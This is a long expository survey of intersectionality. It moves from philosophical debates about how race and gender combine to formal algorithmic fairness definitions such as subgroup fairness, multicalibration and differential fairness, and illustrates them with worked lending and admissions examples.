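Crenshaw wrote that Black women's experience is greater than the sum of racism and sexism. Lawford-Smith and Phelan (2022), in *The Metaphysics of Intersectionality Revisited*, treat this as an empirical claim and complain that few people who make it offer evidence. They do accept some examples, including one from Angela Davis, who wrote about the myth of the enslaved Black woman as a "matriarch". The myth later served to portray Black women as castrators who had taken Black men's rightful place at the head of the family. Lawford-Smith and Phelan think this stereotype would be hard to predict from general knowledge of racism and sexism.

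Lawford-Smith and Phelan are less convinced by some of Crenshaw's own examples. Crenshaw pointed out that far more Black women than white women had to work outside the home, which kept them from meeting norms of femininity such as physical delicacy. Lawford-Smith and Phelan see this as the sum of two familiar effects, because racism caused the poverty that sent Black women out to work and the norms came from sexism.

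A statistician would probably disagree about the word "sum". Black men faced the poverty but not the norm of delicacy, while white women faced the norm but more of them could afford to meet it. If the penalty falls mainly on people who face both, a table of subgroups will show a positive interaction, even though two well-known causes explain it completely. "More than the sum of its parts" can mean that the separate effects on the rates don't add up to the combined effect, or that nobody could have predicted the harm from its causes. Davis's example is strong because it seems to meet both standards, although a table can only test the first.

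Lawford-Smith and Phelan also distinguish how oppression is experienced from what it actually is. A Black woman may be unable to tell whether a hiring committee rejected her because of her race or her sex, even though its members were sexists who had no objection to her race. By the same reasoning, the Combahee River Collective's statement is good evidence of what its members' lives were like, but not good evidence that racism and sexism are a single system.

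### Putting the combined category first

Many intersectional writers would find "interaction" too weak a description of how identities relate, since two separate things can interact. Bernstein, in *The Metaphysics of Intersectionality* (2020), looks for a stronger sense in which "Black" and "woman" might be inseparable. The two are separable in that a person can be one without the other, and a Black woman can coherently wonder what her life would have been like as a man. Bernstein thinks nobody can have a gender without having some race, much as nothing can have a colour without having a shape. But this is true of everyone, so it cannot be what is distinctive about being a Black woman.

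Bernstein then asks what happens to the two categories when they combine. Beams still exist after they are built into a house, but eggs are destroyed when they are baked into a cake. On what she calls the destruction conception, "Black" and "woman" are like the eggs and do not survive in "Black woman".

Bernstein rejects this view, mainly because it implies that Black women are neither Black nor women. It also makes some harms difficult to explain. The novelist Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie described being stopped while entering an expensive hotel in her home town, because people there assumed that a Nigerian woman on her own must be a sex worker. A man who walked in alone was not stopped. Being a woman was evidently part of the reason, but the destruction conception leaves no separate category of "woman" to include in the explanation. Theorists also need to be able to discuss what Black women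 and Jewish women have in common as women. In the loan table, the destruction conception would keep the cell for Black women but make the totals for women and for Black people meaningless.

If the categories "Black" and "woman" survive, Bernstein needs to explain why "Black woman" is more than the two put together. She appeals to what she calls explanatory unity, meaning that some facts have a good explanation only if the combined category is treated as one thing. Her main example is norms about how Black women should wear their hair. These norms apply to Black women as such, and someone who knew only the norms for Black people and the norms for women could not work them out.

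Bernstein goes further and argues that intersectional categories help explain their components. In her view, being a Black woman partly explains being Black and being a woman, and is more fundamental than either. This reverses the usual order, in which the parts of a description explain the whole. For example, someone is a tall, curly-haired person because she is tall and has curly hair. Bernstein compares her view to the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer's argument that a circle is more fundamental than its two semicircles, because they are an arbitrary way of dividing it. She also finds support in ordinary usage, citing Moya Bailey's word "misogynoir", which names a kind of misogyny aimed specifically at Black women.

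If the combined category always came first, explanation would have to keep moving to narrower groups, such as disabled Black women and then disabled Black lesbians. Other philosophers have developed this difficulty into a regress objection. Bernstein avoids it by denying that the most specific category always explains the most. She argues that some combinations matter more than others because they match real divisions in society. This is sensible, but she then needs some other way to find out which combinations those are.

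A table of subgroups can include a row for Black women, but it cannot show that this row explains the totals. The cells determine the totals arithmetically, and not the reverse. But the same is true of a table that sorts applicants by shoe size and star sign, and nobody would conclude that those combinations are fundamental.

### The objection to priority

Lawford-Smith and Phelan's main objection is to the idea that a combined category could explain the single ones. If the oppression of Black women is more than the sum of racism and sexism, nobody can separate out the part due to sex alone. Bernstein could reply that theorists should build their idea of "woman" from information about every group of women. But then the oppression of women as women would include everything that happens to any woman, including racism and poverty, and would no longer be a particular thing that women share.

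Suppose a lender rejects 50% of Black women and 10% of Black men, white women and white men. If the four groups are the same size, the lender rejects 30% of women and 10% of men. A check on gender alone would find a gap of 20 points, but that gap comes entirely from the higher rejection rate for Black women, since the lender rejects white women at the same rate as men.

Lawford-Smith and Phelan point out that isolating the part of each group's experience that has to do with being a woman requires already knowing what it is to be oppressed as a woman, so this obvious repair still relies on the single category "woman". They add that the best explanation is not always true, since scientists often use convenient idealisations. Even if treating Black women as a unit gave the best explanations, it would not follow that the unit was more fundamental.

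The objection succeeds against any general claim that combined categories come first, but explanatory unity could still hold in particular cases, such as norms for hair. Lawford-Smith and Phelan do not want to get rid of intersectional categories. They argue that feminism should keep its focus on sex and at best "also" be intersectional. More broadly, they oppose the view that feminism should replace single-axis analysis. Crenshaw's own account is closer to theirs on this point than popular uses of "intersectionality" might suggest, since she wrote that Black women sometimes suffer discrimination much as white women do.

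The argument favours keeping both the cells and the totals in an audit. The totals can hide harms, as in fairness gerrymandering, but a list of cells alone does not show which harms the groups have in common. In the first lender's figures, women were rejected at a higher rate than men among both white applicants (by 10 points) and Black applicants (by 20), so women of both races faced a gap of at least 10 points. An auditor could find this shared gap only by comparing the cells.

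### Categories as properties of people

Jorba and Rodó-Zárate blame much of the trouble on a mistaken picture of categories. In *Beyond mutual constitution* (2019), they argue that the usual talk of mutual constitution treats race and gender as if they were objects. In *Metaphors of Intersectionality*, they trace the same mistake through the images writers have used. Crenshaw's roads, and later writers' cake ingredients and coloured lights, all exist separately before they meet. Mixing them more thoroughly does not help, because the sugar still existed separately before it went into the cake. A woman, by contrast, always has an age.

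They prefer to compare people to apples in a basket. Every apple has a colour, a size and a taste from the start. These properties can't be separated like ingredients, but a shopper can still distinguish them and sort the apples by any of them. In the same way, being a woman and being Black are distinct properties of one person.

The comparison depends on a distinction between positions and effects. A position is where someone stands in a category, such as being a woman or being 32. If positions constituted each other, changing one should change another, but a person's age would be the same whatever her gender. Effects are the social consequences of positions, and here the categories do depend on each other. Just as shoppers may prize a red apple but not if it is tiny, what it means socially to be 60 may be quite different for a woman and a man. In their view, how effects combine is "always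 an open empirical question".

This account suits a table of subgroups better than the other philosophical accounts do, because the columns record positions and the rates in the cells record effects. It also allows the effects to relate to each other differently in different places, as McCall found when she compared inequality across American cities.

Age is a convenient example because a birth certificate settles it, but race is less fixed. In 2013 the sociologists Andrew Penner and Aliya Saperstein used a long-running American survey to study how changes in people's social class affected the race others assigned to them, and reported that the effects differed for women and men. If so, a person's position in one category can depend on their positions in others, and an auditor who treats the columns as fixed would miss that the race column may already partly reflect gender and class.

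Jorba later developed the idea of effects further with Dan López de Sa in *Intersectionality as emergence* (2024). They propose that intersectional experiences emerge from a conjunction of categories when social structures make those categories relevant to discrimination or privilege. On their view, being a Black woman has distinctive consequences only in a society whose institutions attach consequences to that combination. They see it as a virtue that their view is neutral on deeper metaphysical questions, so someone can accept it without first deciding what race is or whether the combined category is more fundamental. They also claim that it leaves researchers free to choose their explanations and methods.

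Because the view is neutral in this way, it explains little about when a combination of identities will matter or how social structures produce their effects. One table from one bank can show a pattern but not its cause. Researchers could compare tables from before and after a change in the law, or from cities with different job markets, to see whether the distinctive treatment of Black women changes with the social structure. A change would support the view, but an unchanged pattern would not refute it, since other structures might be responsible.

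### Can sex be a cause?

The theories above assume that being a woman can have effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that many of these supposed effects are part of what sex is. They criticize causal diagrams, which some fairness researchers use because comparing rates between groups cannot show what caused a gap.

They use a famous example from graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and only 35% of female applicants. Within departments the gap disappeared, and some departments admitted women at slightly higher rates. Women had applied more often to departments with fewer places for each applicant. The computer scientist Judea Pearl represented this with arrows from sex to department choice, from sex to admission, and from department choice to admission. In equations, with S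 for sex, D for department and A for admission:

D = f(S)

A = g(S, D)

Pearl suggested that the direct arrow from sex to admission represents intentional discrimination. A researcher measures it by imagining that everyone applies to the mathematics department, then comparing admissions if every form were marked "male" with admissions if every form were marked "female". This calculation assumes modularity, meaning that each equation describes a separate mechanism and changing one leaves the others as they were. Under this assumption, the researcher can set everyone's department without altering what sex is or how admissions officers respond to it.

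Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that sex is separate in this way. The diagram makes sense only if there is a "sex-on-its-own", an inherent trait like shoe size that then has effects in society. But sex as a social status consists partly of social practices, such as expectations about which work suits women. As a rough comparison, moving diagonally is part of what makes a chess piece a bishop, not an effect of being one, and a piece that lost that move would no longer be a bishop. Likewise, if nobody treated men and women differently in education, work or family life, "female" would not mean what it means now.

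Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also object on moral grounds that a model reducing sex to a bodily trait leaves out its social meaning, which is what makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong. Refusing to admit people with a certain shoe size would be irrational and unkind, but it would not be wrong in the same way. They instead propose "constitutive diagrams", which would show which practices make up a social group and help people ask how the group's meaning would change if those practices did.

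Their argument is about one category at a time and does not need intersectionality, but it can be extended. If the practices that make up womanhood in the United States have been different for Black and white women, as Crenshaw's remarks on work outside the home suggest, then race is part of what it is to be a woman there. This is probably the clearest meaning anyone has given to the claim that race and gender constitute each other, and it is narrower than saying that neither could exist without the other.

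### How causal modellers can respond

Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2020), in *Causal intersectionality for fair ranking*, offer a different understanding of the arrows. Their paper appeared at about the same time as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's and does not reply to it directly. It ranks people with a causal model that includes interaction. In a simple version, with G for gender, R for race and X for some qualification, the expected score is:

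βX + η₁G + η₂R + η₃GR

G and R equal 1 for people with the privileged status and 0 for others. Yang and colleagues interpret η₁ and η₂ as the effects of structural oppression based on gender and on race, and η₃ as the further effect when the two combine. On this reading, the arrow from gender represents the effect of how society treats people, so we need not assume that a bodily trait produces that effect.

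They illustrate the method with an imaginary moving company that scores job applicants partly on how much weight they can lift. Being a man raises lifting ability by 1 unit, and each unit raises the score by 0.8. Being a man also raises the score directly by 0.12, so the total effect of gender is 0.8 + 0.12 = 0.92. The method calculates what every applicant's score would be if they all belonged to the same subgroup, such as Black women, and ranks them by the result. If lifting is a legitimate requirement, the method keeps each person's real lifting ability and removes only the direct effect of 0.12; otherwise, it removes the total effect of 0.92. Users can also count a qualification as legitimate for gender but not for race.

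This makes the moral choice explicit, an advantage over comparing rates. Yang and colleagues prove that the resulting ranking is fair by their definition if the causal model is correct. But the calculation changes a person's gender while keeping the equations for lifting and scoring fixed, so it assumes modularity. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would ask what it means for someone to be "the same" applicant with all the social consequences of gender replaced.

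*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) responds to this criticism more directly. It cites Hu and Kohler-Hausmann and gives up the imagined change of race or sex. It uses "backtracking" counterfactuals, which keep the causal laws fixed and trace a different result back to the earlier conditions that would have led to it. A researcher asks what would have had to be different for a Black woman, as a Black woman, to get the loan, rather than whether she would have got it as a white man. If she would have needed a much higher starting income than other applicants, that may be evidence of unfairness. The method does not have to assume modularity, but it still treats social categories as labels for groups of people, so it avoids the question of what constitutes them.

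A more modest response is to study only what the decision-maker sees. An experimenter can send employers identical applications under a man's name and a woman's name, since a name on a form can be changed separately from everything else. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that most interpretations of such studies make the same mistake about sex. The experiment still shows that employers reacted to the name, but an account of social meaning is then needed to explain what they were reacting to and why it was wrong.

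### Which readings subgroup data can test

Subgroup data can test the claim that combinations of identities have distinctive effects, provided the researcher states a scale in advance and has a defensible account of causes. The data can also provide some evidence about emergence if they cover several places or periods. In both cases, researchers can say what results would count against the claim.

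No set of rates could settle Bernstein's claim that the combined category comes first, or Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's claim that social practices constitute sex. Two researchers could agree on every number in the loan table and every interaction and still disagree about both claims. To make progress, they would need evidence of how people came to draw and use the categories, along with arguments about what makes a good explanation.

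An auditor can ignore the dispute about priority and report both cells and totals, but the dispute about constitution affects the routine choice of whether to adjust for income and credit history. Auditors often compare applicants who are similar in both, on the assumption that any remaining gap is due to race or gender. If low pay and exclusion from lending are part of what it is to be a Black woman in a given society, this adjustment removes some of what the auditor set out to measure. The adjusted gap would still show how the lender treats applicants with similar files, but not how it treats Black women, most of whom may never have had the chance to build such a file.

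## Formal theory: definitions of fairness over combinations of attributes

Researchers who study fairness mathematically take the attributes in a dataset as given, without asking what constitutes race or sex. They ask what numerical condition would rule out fairness gerrymandering, how an auditor could check that condition across thousands of combinations of attribute values, and what else follows if it holds.

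The same imaginary lender helps compare several of the definitions. It receives equal numbers of applications from four subgroups and approves 60% of white men, 50% of white women, 45% of Black men and 30% of Black women, or 46.25% overall.

### Subgroup fairness

Kearns and colleagues let a subgroup's acceptance rate differ from the overall rate, but they allow less difference for larger subgroups. Let r be the overall rate, r(g) the rate for subgroup g, and share(g) the proportion of applicants who belong to g. A classifier satisfies subgroup fairness if

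share(g) × |r − r(g)| ≤ γ, for every subgroup g in a chosen collection G.

A smaller bound γ (gamma) makes the requirement stricter. In the earlier example of 400 applicants, where the lender accepted only Black men and white women, Black women were a quarter of the applicants and their acceptance rate was 0.5 below the overall rate. The product is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, and the other three combinations of race and gender give the same figure. Groups defined by gender alone or race alone give 0.

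The product can never exceed 0.25, because it is the covariance of two yes-or-no variables, group membership and acceptance. The group of all Black men and all white women reaches this maximum, since it contains half the applicants and the lender accepts all of them. So an auditor will report 0.125 if G contains only combinations such as "Black and female", and 0.25 if G also contains unions of these combinations.

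G cannot contain every possible group, because any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the group of people it wrongly rejected, and nobody could have identified that group beforehand. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit G to groups that a fairly simple rule can pick out from the protected attributes. The rule might be a list of required values, or a points system that includes everyone above some total.

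They multiply by the group's share so that an auditor can estimate the products for all groups from one sample. For d yes-or-no attributes, the sample needs to grow only in proportion to d, although the number of combinations doubles with each attribute. But the weighting gives small groups weak protection. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* points out that if γ is 0.01, a lender can reject every member of a group that makes up less than 1% of applicants and still satisfy the definition.

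Because of the weighting, a model can also meet the bound for every combination of attributes and still exceed it for a single-attribute group. For the lender with four approval rates, the product is 0.25 × 0.1625 = 0.041 for Black women, the highest of the four combinations, and 0.5 × 0.0875 = 0.044 for Black applicants as a whole. With a bound of 0.042, every combination would pass but Black applicants would fail, so an auditor also has to include the single-attribute groups in G.

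### Why auditing is a learning problem

With nine yes-or-no attributes, a computer can check every combination. The auditor can fix each attribute at either value or ignore it, which gives 3⁹ − 1 = 19,682 groups. With 18 attributes, the number Kearns and colleagues used in their test, there are about 387 million groups, and a points system can define many more.

Kearns and colleagues prove that searching for an unfairly treated group is equivalent to a known problem, weak agnostic learning. In this problem, a learner must find a rule that predicts labels better than chance whenever some rule in a given class does clearly better than chance. "Agnostic" means the learner does not assume any rule in the class fits the labels perfectly.

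To turn auditing into learning, the auditor uses the lender's decisions as labels and tries to predict them from protected attributes alone. Suppose the lender accepts half of all applicants. For any group g, consider the rule that predicts acceptance for members and rejection for everyone else, or the reverse if the group's rate is below average. The probability that this rule is right is

½ + 2 × share(g) × |r − r(g)|.

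In the example of 400 applicants, the rule "the lender rejects Black women and accepts everyone else" is wrong only about the 100 white men, so it is right 75% of the time, which matches ½ + 2 × 0.125. The more a group's treatment violates the definition, the better group membership predicts decisions, so an algorithm that finds good predictors also finds badly treated groups.

Weak agnostic learning is computationally hard. Kearns and colleagues conclude that, even if G contains only simple combinations of attributes, no algorithm can audit some populations in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). The theorem depends on "standard" assumptions about which problems are intractable, but they do not list these assumptions.

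Auditing real data may be easier than the worst case, because logistic regression and other ordinary methods often find good predictors in problems that are hard in theory. An auditor can use these methods to search for badly treated groups. If the search finds one, anyone can confirm it from the group's size and two acceptance rates. A negative result is less reliable because the method may have missed a group.

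### The game between Learner and Auditor

Kearns and colleagues train fair classifiers by setting up a game between two algorithms. The Learner chooses classifiers and the Auditor chooses subgroups. They compete over a single number, the classifier's error rate plus a penalty for unfairness, which the Learner tries to lower and the Auditor tries to raise. The version with the strongest guarantee equalises false positive rates, and each round works as follows:

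1. The Learner trains classifiers to keep errors low, taking into account all the penalties from earlier rounds. It adds random noise to the costs so that it does not swing from one extreme to another.
2. The Auditor searches G for the subgroup with the largest weighted gap in false positive rates.
3. If the gap exceeds γ, the Auditor puts the whole penalty on that subgroup. Otherwise it imposes no penalty.
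4. The penalty changes the cost of mistakes in later rounds. If the subgroup's false positive rate is too high, wrongly accepting one of its members now costs more. If the rate is too low, it costs less.

The result is a mixture of classifiers from all the rounds, and the lender draws one at random to make a decision. If both players can solve their learning problems, the mixture's error rate is close to the lowest any fair mixture could achieve, and its weighted gaps exceed γ by at most a small margin.

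With 10,000 examples, a margin of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula in the proof gives about 15 million rounds. For their tests, Kearns and colleagues used a simpler version of the algorithm in which each player responds to the average of the other's past choices. It was fast in practice, but the theory guarantees only that it converges eventually.

A mixture of classifiers can satisfy the definition even if each classifier excludes entire subgroups. For example, a lender could toss a coin to choose between the classifier that accepts only Black men and white women and one that accepts only Black women and white men. Every subgroup would have a 50% chance of acceptance, so the mixture would satisfy the definition even with γ = 0. This would be a lottery if the lender tossed the coin separately for each applicant, but if it tossed the coin once a year, two of the four subgroups would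 get no loans that year.

### Multicalibration

Other definitions apply to predicted probabilities instead of decisions. Suppose a model gives each applicant a score, its estimate of the probability that the applicant will repay. A modest requirement is that scores be right on average in every group S:

|average score in S − true repayment rate in S| ≤ α.

Gohar and Cheng call this kind of requirement multiaccuracy. A lender can meet it and still treat people arbitrarily. If every member of a group has a 50% chance of repaying, the lender could score half of them 1 and the other half 0, and the average score would be correct.

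Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a stronger requirement, multicalibration. Scores must be right on average within every group S in a collection C, and also among the members of S who share a score v:

|v − true repayment rate among members of S with score v| ≤ α.

About 70% of the Black women with a score of 0.7 should repay, though the full definition allows exceptions for a fraction α of each group. The collection C can contain any sufficiently large group that a simple computation on people's data can pick out, such as everyone who shares four particular features. The groups may overlap and need not involve protected attributes.

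Hébert-Johnson and colleagues wanted to prevent predictions that ignore differences within a group because finding them takes effort. For example, a lender might give everyone in a poor community the same low score because studying them more closely would bring in little profit. The scores could be right on average but too low for the people who were very likely to repay. If a rule in C can identify those people, multicalibration requires the lender to give them accurate scores.

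The training algorithm is a loop of corrections:

1. Give everyone a score of ½.
2. For each group in C and each score, find the members of the group who have that score, and compare it with their repayment rate in the data.
3. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, shift the scores of all those people by the difference.
4. Repeat until a full pass through the groups changes nothing.

In practice, the algorithm sorts scores into narrow bands and skips bands with too few people. The loop has to end because every correction brings the scores closer to the truth. If the scores of n people are too low by δ on average, raising them all by δ reduces the sum of squared errors by

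Σ(p − x)² − Σ(p − x − δ)² = nδ²,

where p is a person's true probability and x is the old score. The initial sum is finite and each correction removes at least some minimum amount, so there can be only a limited number of corrections. The same reasoning explains why multicalibration costs almost nothing in accuracy.

For example, suppose each of the four subgroups has 100 applicants, and 80% of Black men and white women would repay, but only 40% of Black women and white men. If C contains only men, women, Black people and white people, the loop finds a repayment rate of 60% in every group, raises all scores to 0.6 and stops.

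Adding just Black women to C is enough for the loop to correct all four scores. Black women have a score of 0.6 but only 40% repay, so the loop lowers their score to 0.4. The women still at 0.6 are now all white, and 80% of them repay, so their score rises to 0.8. The Black applicants still at 0.6 are all men, and their score also rises to 0.8. Only white men remain at 0.6, and their score falls to 0.4.

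Although these scores are perfectly accurate for every subgroup, they can lead to the most unequal decisions possible. If the lender accepts everyone with a score above 0.5, it will accept all the Black men and white women and reject everyone else, which is the original example of fairness gerrymandering. With the cruder scores, it would have accepted everyone.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues recognize that multicalibration conflicts with equal error rates, but argue that accuracy is sometimes the better goal. For example, Tay-Sachs, a genetic disease, is more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A company that predicts genetic risk should not lower its estimates for Ashkenazi customers to match everyone else's. It also should not rely on ancestry alone, because multicalibration requires it to predict accurately within each population.

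The argument is less convincing for loans, because discrimination can reduce people's ability to repay. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that multicalibration does not address "unfair" data, and that preferential treatment may be appropriate where past discrimination has lowered a group's salaries. They also prove that, in the worst case, achieving multicalibration is as hard as weak agnostic learning.

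### Differential fairness

Foulds and colleagues compare subgroups directly with one another, using ratios and ignoring the size of each group. A classifier is ε-differentially fair if

e^(−ε) ≤ P(Ŷ = y | s) / P(Ŷ = y | t) ≤ e^ε

for every outcome y and every pair of subgroups s and t, where each subgroup is a full combination of attribute values. The number e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is 0 if all subgroups have identical chances.

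For the lender with approval rates of 60%, 50%, 45% and 30%, the largest ratio between two groups' approval rates is 60/30 = 2. The definition also covers refusals, where the largest ratio is 70/40 = 1.75. The larger ratio determines ε, so the lender is ε-differentially fair with ε = ln 2, or about 0.69. The four-fifths rule allows ratios of favourable outcomes down to 0.8, which corresponds to ε = −ln 0.8, or about 0.22, so this lender far exceeds that limit.

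Differential fairness can be much stricter than the four-fifths rule because it also covers refusals. Suppose another lender approves 98% of one group and 90% of another. The ratio of approval rates is 0.92, which passes the rule easily. But the second group's refusal rate is five times the first's, so ε is ln 5, or about 1.61.

Foulds and colleagues borrowed the form of their definition from differential privacy, which limits what anyone can learn about a person from a published result. Their definition limits what someone can infer about a borrower's race and gender from a loan decision. Before hearing the decision, an outsider would think an applicant to the first lender equally likely to be a white man or a Black woman. After learning that the lender approved the loan, the outsider should think the applicant twice as likely to be a white man as a Black woman, which is the largest ratio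 that ε allows.

Ignoring group size gives small groups the same protection as large ones. Suppose a classifier accepts 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. The minority's weighted gap, in the sense of Kearns and colleagues, is 0.175 if it is half the population and 0.007 if it is 1%, but ε is ln 8, or about 2.08, in both cases. However, estimating ε requires enough data on every subgroup.

### Why the guarantee passes from combinations to single attributes

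If a classifier is ε-differentially fair for combinations of race and gender, it is also ε-differentially fair for race alone and for gender alone. To prove this, take any outcome y, and let m and M be its lowest and highest probabilities among the combinations. By assumption, M/m is at most e^ε. The probability for women is a weighted average:

P(y | woman) = Σ P(y | woman, race) × P(race | woman), summed over races.

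Like any average, this one must lie between m and M. The probability for men also lies between m and M, even if the two groups differ in racial make-up. The ratio of two numbers in this range cannot exceed M/m, which is at most e^ε. The same argument applies to any selection of attributes, such as gender and citizenship after averaging over race.

For the lender with ε = 0.69, the approval rates are 52.5% for men and 40% for women, which gives ε = 0.27. The rates are 55% for white applicants and 37.5% for Black applicants, which gives ε = 0.38. However, a small ε for each attribute does not guarantee a small ε for their combinations. In the example of 400 applicants, ε is 0 for race and 0 for gender, but no finite ε is large enough for the combinations, because some acceptance rates are zero.

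Foulds and colleagues illustrate the theorem with university admissions, using figures adapted from a study of kidney stone treatments:

| Admitted | Gender A | Gender B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) | 315 of 357 (88%) |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 247 of 343 (72%) |
| Both | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) | 562 of 700 (80%) |

Applicants of gender A are admitted at a higher rate than those of gender B within each race but at a lower rate overall, an example of Simpson's paradox. This happens because three-quarters of gender A applicants belong to race 2, which has the lower admission rate. The value of ε is 1.51 for the combinations, 0.87 for race and 0.23 for gender, as the theorem requires. The theorem limits the size of a gap on a single attribute but not which group it favors. Race and gender would pass the four-fifths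 rule separately, where the lowest ratio is 0.82, but the combinations would fail, with a lowest ratio of 0.74.

Foulds and colleagues also define a version for cases where another factor, such as the department a student applies to, could legitimately explain a gap. It requires ε-differential fairness within each department. This does not in general guarantee ε-differential fairness for the university as a whole, although they state that it does. Suppose one department admits 80% of its applicants and another admits 20%, whatever their gender, and that 90% of men apply to the first and 90% of women to the second. Then ε is 0 within each department, but the university admits 74% of men and 26% of women, so ε is about 1.05 overall. The earlier proof works because differential fairness limits the ratio between any two cells, whereas this version only limits ratios between cells in the same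 department.

### Comparing the best and worst treated groups

*Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021) proposes a simpler measure. An auditor calculates a chosen statistic for every subgroup and divides the lowest value by the highest. A ratio of 1 means that all subgroups have the same value. Applied to approval rates, the measure extends the four-fifths rule to combinations of attributes. The lender with four approval rates scores 30/60 = 0.5. The measure also works for other statistics, such as each subgroup's share of the top results in a ranking.

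The measures give quite different pictures of the two examples:

| Measure | Approval rates of 60, 50, 45 and 30% | The 400 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Largest share × gap, combinations | 0.041 | 0.125 |
| Largest share × gap, single attributes | 0.044 | 0 |
| ε, combinations | 0.69 | No finite value |
| ε, single attributes | 0.38 | 0 |
| Lowest ÷ highest approval rate, combinations | 0.50 | 0 |
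| Lowest ÷ highest approval rate, single attributes | 0.68 | 1 |

Ghosh and colleagues tested their measure on a model that predicts which law students will pass the bar exam. The false negatives were students who passed although the model predicted they would fail. The false negative rate was 0.24% for Asian women and 6.53% for Black men, a ratio of about 0.04. The ratios were much less extreme for gender alone (0.36) and for white against non-white students (0.40).

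The ratio for the same set of predictions depends heavily on what the auditor counts. Among students who passed, the model correctly predicted a pass for 99.8% of Asian women and 93.5% of Black men, a ratio of 0.94, which would satisfy the four-fifths rule. An auditor also needs to look at the rates themselves, since a lender could achieve a perfect ratio by cutting every subgroup's approval rate to 30%.

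### When single attributes are enough

Organisations often have enough data to study each attribute separately but not every combination. Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, ask when the separate results put a limit on the combined ones. Let u be the logarithm of the largest ratio between combinations, which is the smallest ε that satisfies differential fairness. Let u₁, u₂ and so on be the same quantity for each attribute alone. They prove that

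u ≤ u₁ + u₂ + … + u_d

if two conditions hold. The d attributes must be statistically independent in the population, and they must also be independent among people who receive the same decision. For two attributes with values a and b, these conditions imply that

P(y | a, b) = P(y | a) × P(y | b) / P(y).

The ratios for the separate attributes then multiply, so their logarithms add. Suppose a lender receives equal numbers of applications from four groups and approves 60% of white men, 50% of white women, 48% of Black men and 40% of Black women. Men's approval rate is 1.2 times women's, and white applicants' is 1.25 times Black applicants'. The largest ratio between any two of the four groups' approval rates is 60/40 = 1.5, which equals 1.2 × 1.25.

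Even when attributes are independent in the population, a classifier that is fair on each attribute can be unfair on their combinations. Molina and Loiseau give an example with four groups of equal size, in which the classifier accepts 75% of two groups and 25% of the other two, arranged diagonally as in the example of 400 applicants. Race and gender are independent in this population, and neither shows a gap on its own, but the highest acceptance rate among the combinations is three times the lowest. Race and gender are no longer independent among the people accepted, because the acceptance rate depends on the combination of the two.

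Molina and Loiseau say that their conditions almost never hold. For a yes-or-no decision, they are even more restrictive than they appear. Let p be the acceptance rate, Δ₁ the difference between accepted and rejected applicants in the share who are women, and Δ₂ the difference in the share who are Black. The two kinds of independence together imply that

p(1 − p) × Δ₁ × Δ₂ = 0.

For the condition to hold among both accepted and rejected applicants, either gender or race must make no difference to acceptance, unless the lender accepts everyone or no one. The lender with acceptance rates of 60%, 50%, 48% and 40% meets the condition only among accepted applicants, so the multiplication rule works for its acceptances but not its rejections. Molina and Loiseau prove a version of the rule that covers only one outcome, and that version applies here.

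For the general case, they prove a weaker bound that holds for all but a fraction δ of randomly chosen comparisons between groups. It adds 2√2 × s/√δ to the sum for the separate attributes, where s measures how far the attributes are from meeting the two conditions. This added term can be very large. In the example with rates of 75% and 25%, s is about 0.48. With δ = 0.1, the upper bound on the ratio is about 70, although no ratio exceeds 3.

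They accept that their bounds are loose, but they found that the simple sum was a reasonable estimate of u on average in US census data with eight protected attributes. They improve the estimate by merging attributes, for instance by treating race and gender as one attribute with four values if there is enough data. However, a lender can satisfy the relaxed definition while treating a small number of people extremely badly.

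### Choosing the groups

A proof about any of these definitions applies only to the groups that someone supplies. Suppose a lender approves 45% of applicants in each of the four combinations of race and gender, so that ε is 0, and a quarter of the Black women who apply are disabled. The lender could approve 60% of the other Black women and none of the disabled ones, and the approval rate for Black women would still be 45%. The inheritance theorem extends the fairness guarantee only to broader groups than those in the table, so it offers no protection on an attribute that nobody recorded, such as disability in this example.

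These definitions limit the groups mainly for technical reasons. Kearns and colleagues needed rules simple enough to learn from a sample, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues needed groups large enough to measure. Ghosh and colleagues note that their method requires age to be divided into bands and cannot represent partial membership, such as a multiracial person's. Gohar and Cheng observe that definitions of intersectional fairness differ mainly in how they limit the number of subgroups. Following Kong, they warn that an arbitrary limit can repeat the gerrymandering it was meant to prevent.

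Like subgroup parity, these definitions treat all group labels alike. Swapping "Black women" and "white men" throughout a table and in the list of groups to check would not change the value of any measure.

The measures also do not identify the cause of a gap, as Foulds and colleagues acknowledge about their own. The lender's four approval rates would give an ε of 0.69 whether they resulted from a prejudiced loan officer or from unequal wages, but replacing the loan officer would help only in the first case.

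## Measurement research: choosing categories and estimating results for small groups

Every formal definition of fairness needs a list of groups and a rate for each one. Somebody has to decide which group each person belongs to, and the rates must often be estimated from very few people. An auditor can make serious errors at either step even if the mathematics is correct.

### What a race column records

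In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones. Researchers have argued over this result ever since, but few have asked where the race data came from. The journalists got it from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) report in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* that one of the journalists did not know how the office had classified people. Police may record race based on what people say about themselves, other state records or an officer's impression, and one person's race can differ between records in the same jurisdiction.

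These methods measure different things. Hanna and colleagues adapt a list by the sociologist Wendy Roth, which matches each measure of race to questions it may suit:

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | Questions it may suit |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | Open question with no set answers | Voting, political mobilisation |
| Self-classification | Box ticked on a form | Disease rates, population change |
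| Observed race, by appearance | An interviewer's first impression | Racial profiling |
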